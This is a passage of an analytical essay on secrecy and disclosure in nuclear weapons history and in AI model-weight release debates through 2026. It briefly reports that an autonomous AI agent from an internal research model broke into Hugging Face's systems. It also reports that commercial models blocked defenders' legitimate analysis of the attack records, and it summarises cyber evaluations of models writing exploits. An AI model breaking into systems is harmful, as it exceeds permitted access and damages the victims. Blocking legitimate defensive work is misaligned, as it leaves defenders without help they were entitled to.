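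Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for hydrogen bombs. Of the four countries that followed the United States, three moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, and China needed only three years. This partly supports Warren's fear, because it suggests that once a country has a fission bomb, the main remaining obstacle may be an idea that someone could print. But none of these countries had Morland's article, so keeping the idea out of print had not delayed them for long.

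After any attempt to uninvent nuclear weapons, people would still know that a bomb is possible, and reactor engineers and explosives specialists would keep many of the necessary skills. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* reports that American laboratories have trained new weapons scientists since explosive testing ended, using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The skills can therefore outlast testing, which is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about what would happen if design work stopped altogether. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside dismantling the institutions and materials that support the weapons.

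The evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a bomb program is stronger than the evidence that losing such knowledge could uninvent nuclear weapons. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and points out that a government can shorten the delay by hiring someone who has it. He notes that Iran appears to have employed a former Soviet weapons scientist.

### The Iraqi documents of 2006

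In March 2006 the American government opened a website for documents its forces had captured in Iraq. Republican members of Congress had pressed for this, hoping volunteers would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons that official translators had missed. By autumn the site included about a dozen documents with diagrams and calculations from Iraq's nuclear weapons research before 1991. Iraq had prepared accounts of this work for United Nations inspectors.

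International Atomic Energy Agency officials privately complained to the American ambassador. On 2 November, after *The New York Times* asked about the experts' concerns, the government shut down the whole site. Some of the specialists who spoke to the newspaper thought the documents went beyond anything else publicly available.

Iraq had never finished a bomb, so its papers could not assure a reader that a design worked. According to MacKenzie, an American weapons designer who had studied Iraq's successive designs called them "all primitive", though each improved on the one before. A record of failed attempts can still save a newcomer time, which is what Warren feared Morland's article would do. There is no public evidence that any weapons programme used the documents, but the government could not recall copies already downloaded. As in the Los Alamos library, officials had released the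 material themselves, and journalists and researchers drew attention to the mistake.

### Has anyone built a bomb from open publications?

No state or group is known to have built a nuclear weapon from open publications alone. All nine nuclear-armed states had large government programmes, and several had stolen designs or foreign help. Published work also contributed. Soviet engineers consulted the Smyth Report, and Indian engineers used the chemistry presented at Geneva. South Africa may come closest to an exception. Its small programme began with studies of the published literature and produced six fairly simple bombs, but it also had to enrich its own uranium. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both wanted nuclear weapons, but neither is known to have obtained enough fissile material for one.

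Warren had predicted "direct, immediate and irreparable" damage from Morland's article. No new country claimed a hydrogen bomb test until India did in 1998, and outside experts dispute that claim. North Korea claimed one within the next two decades. This is good evidence against immediate damage, but weaker evidence that the article saved nobody any time, because few countries had the fission bomb they would have needed to make use of it, and weapons programmes do not disclose which sources they used.

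The lack of cases is even less informative about terrorists, because no group is known to have obtained fissile material and tried to build a bomb from public designs alone. If twenty groups had done so and all failed, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance of success for such a group was below about 14 percent. Terrorists' failure to get a bomb shows only that publications are not enough without the material. Selden, who had done the design work himself, thought a terrorist group could succeed if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The risk from designs already in print therefore depends heavily on how well governments guard their plutonium and enriched uranium.

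## What nuclear states tell their adversaries

Nuclear states hide how their weapons work, but they usually want their adversaries to know that the weapons exist. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the other side expect an unacceptable response, so it depends on what the other side believes. In a simple model, a government decides against an attack if

p × C > G

Here G is what the attacker hopes to gain, C is the damage it would suffer from retaliation, and p is its own estimate of the chance of retaliation. If the damage would be a hundred times the gain, an estimate of just over 1 percent is enough to deter the attacker. A secret weapon may raise the real chance of retaliation, but it leaves p unchanged because the attacker does not know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth after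 any nuclear attack, but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers.

### Concealing or revealing a weapon

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that the film's machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, but some real military advantages disappear once the other side learns of them. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the Americans took years to recover some of their tracking ability. A government that hides such an advantage gets no deterrence from it. If the government announces the advantage without proof, its rival may not believe the claim, but a demonstration may show the rival how to defeat the advantage.

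Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition, when a government is trying to impress rivals and allies rather than win a battle. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if it could replace the advantage it loses by doing so, and if the rival would struggle to respond.

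Their 2017 article gives an example of each choice. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about it. The Americans had other ways of listening, and changing procedures across the whole air defence force would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

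A government can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks Green and Long should have made more of this. In November 1988 the US Air Force unveiled the B-2, a bomber designed to be hard to detect by radar, but let guests see it only from the front. A magazine photographed the back from a small plane. Holmes adds that nobody can practise properly with a weapon too secret to use, so concealment can make it less effective in war as well as useless for deterrence. Allison and Herzog (2020) replied to Green and Long that disclosure also risks spreading the technology to other countries.

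The theory is hard to test because historians cannot study the best-kept secrets. It suggests why nuclear warheads are easier to talk about than submarine tracking. An adversary who learned where a country's submarines were could use that to destroy them, but learning that the country has 4,000 warheads is no help in destroying the warheads. A country with very few warheads has more reason to keep the number secret.

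### A stockpile too small to show

The United States had 13 nuclear weapons in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to totals that the government released decades later, transcribed in the US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. The early weapons were not ready to use, because specialists had to assemble each one from parts.

Congress knew as little about these numbers as most of Truman's officials did. On 31 January 1949 Senator McMahon, the new chairman of the congressional committee overseeing the weapons programme, told an audience in Detroit that he did not know how many bombs the country had. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The actual number was about fifty. McMahon thought the question of whether to publish it went to the heart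 of democratic government, but he had not made up his mind.

The secrecy allowed the United States to look stronger than it was. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, it sent B-29 bombers to Britain and did not correct newspapers that assumed they could carry atomic bombs, although none had the necessary modifications. But after hearing about that spring's successful bomb tests, Truman said that if "Stalin and his boys" could see one of these things, there would be no question of another war, as Wellerstein recounts in an extract published by CrimeReads. A demonstration would have shown the bombs' power without revealing how few the United States had.

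Nobody knows whether the bluff affected Stalin. He may not have been fooled, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who spied for the Soviet Union, had access to figures on Allied uranium supplies until 1948. If the secrecy worked, the reason for it soon weakened, since the American stockpile reached 299 weapons in 1950 and 841 in 1952. The government did not publish the stockpile's current size until 2010. Secrecy still causes similar problems inside the American government. Green and Long quote a war-gamer who called secret weapons "magic pixie dust", because the players learn nothing about them and have to trust that they will work.

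### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The Soviet Union tried a similar bluff with missiles. It tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts had little evidence to check such claims against, because the Soviet Union kept foreigners away from its military sites. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws mainly on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. People called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap.

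President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the predictions. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found very few signs of missile bases. But he would not cite this evidence publicly because the flights were secret. Soviet radar operators had tracked the planes from the beginning, so the secrecy mainly kept the information from Americans. John F. Kennedy attacked Eisenhower's administration over the missile gap in the 1960 presidential campaign.

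In August 1960 the first film that the Air Force recovered from a Corona spy satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, another year of pictures had led analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg remembered the new figure as four missiles at a single site, against about forty American ones. He concluded that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in those years if it had wanted to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and that it had chosen not to.

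In a speech to businessmen on 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, let Soviet leaders know that Washington had learned how few missiles they had. He listed American forces and said that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He could leave out the satellite evidence because Soviet leaders already knew the size of their own missile force.

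The essay calls the speech provocative. Four days earlier, Khrushchev had dropped a deadline for settling the status of Berlin, and he could easily have taken the speech as a humiliating reply. The essay's claim that the enormous Soviet bomb test of 30 October was also a response is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech, on the day he dropped the deadline. Its suggestion that the speech contributed to the Cuban missile crisis is more plausible. After his bluff failed, Khrushchev could partly make up for his shortage of ICBMs by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, although he also wanted to protect the island from invasion.

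It is uncertain how much the false estimates sped up the arms race. The essay suggests that they brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. But Eisenhower had already made the missiles a top priority in 1955, and Kennedy continued a large build-up after he knew there was no missile gap. Even so, secrecy had let Khrushchev claim a strength he lacked, and the United States prepared for the force he claimed to have. His boasts also made it harder for any American politician to argue for fewer missiles.

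### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

In 1962 the Kennedy administration began putting locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe. Members of Congress had found some of the weapons on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American soldier. The lock, called a permissive action link, kept anyone without a code from arming the weapon. The administration wanted Moscow to learn about the locks, and in December a Defense Department lawyer, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech.

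The Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a weapon, so they had an interest in the Soviet Union adopting coded locks too. Explaining the idea did little harm, since knowing that a lock exists does not reveal its code. Yet the United States has not always shared such technology. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why, using American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China.

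Ding's explanation, as Hatz summarises it, depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two governments trust each other. The first locks were simple, and a competent engineer who heard about them could design one. Later versions are part of the warhead's internal design, so an expert who explains how to install one may reveal how their own country's warhead works or learn how the other country's does. Sharing these versions requires close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust. Hatz notes that Ding applies the point to proposals for similar locks on AI.

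Both the United States and Pakistan had concerns about putting American locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons, but had decided not to share the locks. American officials worried about the law and about revealing too much about their own weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

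There are only a few cases, and the United States is the supplier in all of them, so they cannot show that complexity matters in general. The effects of trust and politics are also hard to separate, because governments that trust each other enough to discuss warheads usually have less to fear from each other already. But the 1962 disclosure shows that two hostile governments can benefit from sharing safety knowledge when the idea is useful without the details.

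### Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its leaders have said only that it will not be the first country to introduce them into the Middle East. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as Israel did not test or declare a weapon. In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona to a British newspaper. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Israel has about 90 warheads and calls it the most opaque nuclear state.

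Israel can deter its adversaries without announcing that it has nuclear weapons. Foreign estimates, Vanunu's photographs and the government's refusal to deny having them have been enough to convince those adversaries that the weapons exist. A declaration would put Arab governments under more pressure to seek a bomb of their own, and Washington would find it harder to overlook Israel's weapons while opposing other countries' programmes.

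It is hard to tell how well the policy deters attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, three years after American newspapers had reported that Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. But they attacked territory that Israel had occupied in 1967, and they may have thought that Israel would use nuclear weapons only if its survival were at stake. A public declaration might not have changed that calculation. The policy also restricts public discussion in Israel. Newspapers there usually have to attribute statements about the arsenal to foreign sources, and parliament can hardly debate the size or purpose of weapons that the government does not acknowledge.

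### Why did the Soviet Union hide Perimeter?

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a command system meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. It somewhat resembled the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. According to former Soviet officers, the leaders would activate the system in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then launch special rockets if three conditions were met: the crew had prior authorisation from the high command, had lost contact with it, and had detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The rockets would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the missiles below. Most accounts say people made the final decision, though some describe the system as more automatic.

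The American public first learned about Perimeter in 1993, from Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, thought keeping it secret was foolish, since it could deter the Americans only if they knew about it. The Americans already expected retaliation for an ordinary attack, but Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could kill them within minutes, before they could order it. If the Soviets had publicised Perimeter, Washington would have known that such a strike would not prevent retaliation.

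One explanation for the secrecy is that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders. If they received an uncertain warning of an attack, they could wait instead of firing at once, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter could serve this purpose without the Americans knowing about it. Another possibility is that the military feared countermeasures. The system relied on a few bunkers, rockets and radio links, which an attacker could have tried to destroy or jam. This would fit Green and Long's theory, since the Soviet Union could not easily have replaced the system. Or the secrecy may have had no strategic purpose and come only from the habit of classifying everything about nuclear command. Nearly all the evidence comes from interviews with retired officers, and it does not rule out any of these reasons, the first two of which could both be true.

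### How open nuclear states are now

Nuclear states have become more secretive about their arsenals in recent years. The estimates in this table come from Kristensen and colleagues' overview, updated for 2026. They include warheads available to the military but exclude those waiting for dismantlement.

| Country | Estimated warheads, early 2026 | Official information |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Stopped sharing treaty data on deployed long-range weapons in 2023 |
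| United States | 3,700 | Last published total is for September 2023 |
| China | 620 | No published total |
| France | 290 | Stopped publishing figures in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Publishes an upper limit of 260, but since 2021 no actual numbers |
| Israel | 90 | Does not acknowledge having weapons |

American policy on disclosing the size of the nuclear stockpile has changed with the president. The Obama administration published the total in 2010, and the first Trump administration stopped doing so in 2019. The Biden administration resumed in 2021, refused requests for the next two years, and then released the September 2023 total of 3,748 warheads in July 2024. The US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) justified that release as a contribution to non-proliferation and disarmament. Officials had used earlier figures to rebut rumours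 that the country was secretly building up its arsenal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*. The September 2023 total is still the latest official figure in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*.

The secrecy hid little from specialists. When the US government announced a stockpile of 5,113 warheads in 2010, the total was only 87 away from an outside estimate made the year before, according to Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. In 2024 the outside estimate was 40 too low, but the estimators could start from the official figure published in 2021. Rival intelligence agencies presumably did at least as well.

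Britain and France have smaller arsenals and have chosen more ambiguity. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the British government reaffirmed its policy of ambiguity in 2025, which will make any increase hard to confirm. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered more warheads and ended the publication of French totals (Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). He said he wanted "to put an end to any speculation" (European Pravda, *Macron*, 2026). Withholding the number seems more likely to encourage speculation, and if adversaries guess too high, they may build more weapons in response, as the United States did during the missile gap years.

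The United States and Russia made their most detailed disclosures to each other rather than to the public. Under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications by the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Each government learned which missiles and bombers the other had and where they were based, while citizens mostly saw totals. In Bohr's open world, citizens would have seen this information too. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) judged that by September the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. Russians now have to rely on foreign estimates of the size of their own country's arsenal. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces put the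 total at about 4,600, somewhat above Kristensen and Korda's estimate.

Officials have also told their own public less about American nuclear bombs in Europe than their adversaries probably know. The National Security Archive complained in 2015 that the US government still treated past deployments in countries such as Italy, Turkey and the Netherlands as an official secret, decades after the Cold War. Outside analysts publish estimates that about 100 bombs are now at six or seven European bases, and Russian intelligence probably knows at least as much as they do. Official silence may still help host governments avoid an argument at home by keeping information from voters, but deterrence does not require it.

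## Releasing or withholding AI models, 2019–2026

A company that publishes an AI model's weights gives away the model itself, unlike a government that only discloses how many warheads it has. AI developers have argued since 2019 about when to release weights, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments both moved to restrict what companies may share abroad.

### GPT-2 and the LLaMA leak

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible news articles, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) recounts that critics called the decision futile or a way of creating hype. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

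Outside researchers studied GPT-2's risks in the meantime. People in a Cornell University survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

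The delay did little harm, but it probably had little benefit. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model about five times as large. Some developers, including Hugging Face, a company that distributes other people's models, chose to hold back their own large versions. But two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that withholding was pointless. One group's refusal to wait was enough to undo the others' restraint, as it had been with the French physicists in 1939.

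On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) dates the leak of the weights to 3 March. Rivals had needed skill and computers to reproduce GPT-2, but any approved recipient could leak LLaMA by sharing a file. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

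### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The GPT-2 dispute prompted Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, to develop a general test for when publication helps attackers or defenders. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or could not use it. It helps them most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Whether it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and on how many people would start working on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists and how easily it can spread.

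Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence of publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher could say that, and then everyone would publish. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Many arguments for releasing text generators came from computer security, where publishing a flaw often makes people safer. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and software updates deliver it automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits that a software update can't change, such as recognising people by voice. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to obtain money. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and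 Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that openness protects people less in AI than in computer security.

They used uranium enrichment as a contrasting case. Publishing the details in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either protect itself, because centrifuge blueprints don't help anyone build a bunker. A footnote makes an exception for basic knowledge of the bomb, such as the size of explosions and the threat of fallout. This distinction between design information and hazard information suggests that a developer can withhold a model's weights and still explain what the model can do.

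The paper dealt mainly with fake text and voices. Governments now worry at least as much about models that can break into computers. The test should favour openness more for these models, because software flaws can be fixed. But attackers can use the fixes to find the flaws. According to *Open-weight models*, an index of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, in October 2026 an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. If such attacks become routine, fixes will do less to make disclosure safe.

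### How far do open models trail?

How long withholding works depends partly on how soon someone publishes a model of similar ability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured this delay for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks covering a wider range of abilities.

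| Source | What it measured | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability on a combined index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability on a combined index | 4 months on average |
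| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |

The larger gap on private tests may mean that developers of open models tune them to public test questions. If so, results on public tests overstate how close open models are to the frontier. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of each one.

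Models only months apart can also differ greatly in ability. AISI found that two closed models in April 2026 had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill it had seen. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, the best open model in AISI's earlier tests, produced a complete exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 could still attack small, poorly defended networks without human guidance once the testers had given it a way in.

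Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Such a release is more useful to a government or a large company than to a lone criminal, at least until someone makes a smaller version or rents out access. Other open models are much cheaper to use. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

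### One model with two levels of access

A company that keeps its model weights private can offer different customers different abilities. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The company can also watch for misuse, change the safeguards or end a customer's access. It would lose these options if it published the weights.

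Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI later said the main cause was one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions, but the commercial models they tried blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

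The incident is good evidence that restrictions can fail the people they are meant to protect, but it does not show that publishing the strongest models would make defenders safer overall, since attackers would get them too. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted open model ready for emergencies. Special access like that for Mythos might also solve the problem, but only for organisations that apply before they need it, which a small hospital may not think to do.

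### Distillation and theft

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers, which the company sells. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

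How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is as disputed as how much time spies saved the Soviet Union. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Everyone quoted had some reason to favour their own account, and nobody has published an estimate of how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation.

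The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at writing exploits. That would make sense if the American models had refused to write exploits for the people copying them. In that case, a company's safeguards would limit what rivals could copy as well as what customers could do with its models, but the test results alone cannot establish this.

Closed developers also spend heavily to prevent theft of their models' weights, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a research institute in Washington. Even perfect security would not stop rivals from distilling those models or developing their own independently.

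### Export controls in Washington and Beijing

The American government briefly tried to control access to models as well as their weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a Lawfare article, describes an order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The order required a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers.

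Corgea, a security company, reports in its blog post *The Crypto Wars Are Back* that the government lifted the controls after three weeks, and complains that they mostly gave Chinese laboratories time to catch up. Three weeks is a small part of a lead of several months, so the loss to American users probably mattered more. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

China's draft controls take nearly the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get a simpler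 licensing procedure. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until it publishes a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. It is too early to know whether it is one, because the effect depends on which models the list covers and how easily their developers can get licences.

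### A model of who gets delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare four policies for a model that could do harm. The developer can keep it on its own servers, give selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publish them with removable safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. The result depends on three groups of people:

- sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, who can steal the model, distil it or find a substitute;
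- opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is freely available;
- defenders, such as companies and volunteers who maintain software.

Withholding a model delays attackers and defenders until each obtains an adequate substitute. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives those adversaries an advantage. That can justify publication, but not always, because publication also gives the model to opportunistic attackers who had no substitute.

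In the simplest version of Commey's model, the condition under which withholding is better than publishing reduces to

H × ρ / (λ + ρ) > B

H is the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. They find a substitute at rate λ, so they wait 1/λ years on average, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. B is the net value of publishing's other effects. It includes better defence and wider economic benefits, minus the harm from opportunistic attackers and from being unable to recall the weights. If B is negative, withholding is always better.

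Commey's standard example has λ = 0.95, an average wait of just over a year, and ρ = 0.35. Withholding then avoids 0.35 / 1.30, or about 27 percent, of the harm from sophisticated adversaries. It is worth doing only if this avoided harm exceeds the other net benefits of publishing. If adversaries needed five years on average, λ would be 0.2 and withholding would avoid 64 percent of the harm.

In the full version of Commey's model, selected defenders can also use an early copy of the AI model to put protection in place. With the standard numbers, the best policy is to give them the AI model first and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, and permanent control is clearly worse than both. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit he set.

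He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and publishing almost without safeguards in 7 percent. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 33 percent and permanent control in 32 percent. The percentages therefore reflect the ranges he chose more than how often each policy would work in practice.

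None of the inputs is measured, and the result depends heavily on one that Commey never varies, a steep discount rate of 35 percent a year. The simple version assumes that adversaries, once they have the capability, do the same damage every year forever, so a delay only postpones the damage. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the same one-year delay would avoid only 5 percent of the harm. Withholding is worth much more if people use the time to become harder to attack.

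### Toner's case for buying time

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the main reason to withhold a model is to gain time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the first developer to reach a new capability pays a great deal for it, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. Stopping the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. She calls the period before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments and companies should use it to prepare.

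AISI uses similar reasoning when it describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time. By its measurements, defenders have about half a year. Commey's model gives a rough idea of whether that is enough. The chance that a defender finishes before an adversary finds a substitute can be no higher than

μ / (μ + λ)

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place. Suppose adversaries simply wait for open models and get one after six months on average, so that λ = 2. Defenders who need about five months, as in Commey's standard example (μ = 2.5), would finish first at most 56 percent of the time. Those who need a year would manage it at most a third of the time. The calculation is crude, since Commey cautions that a gap between release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs. Still, it suggests that a faster response by defenders could be worth as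 much as a longer delay.

Toner's argument works best where a remedy exists, as it does for most software flaws. It is weaker for a danger such as an engineered virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine could take much longer than the buffer lasts. Shevlane and Dafoe's test leads to the same distinction. Defenders also need to know what threats to prepare for, so a developer that withholds a model without explaining what it can do wastes much of the time it has gained.

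### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights say that people can inspect and adapt such models and run them without sending private data to anyone else. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that American leadership depends on spreading AI through the economy as well as on building the best model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells computing services on which customers run open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes policies that hold back domestic open models as the greatest single threat to American leadership.

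Opponents point out that publication is permanent. AISI recognises the benefits of open models but says releasing one with dangerous capabilities creates a lasting risk of misuse, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement about the Hugging Face attack. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

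Some opponents worry about investment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open models discourage companies from paying to develop better ones. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. OpenAI would gain from less competition from open models, while Microsoft would gain from more.

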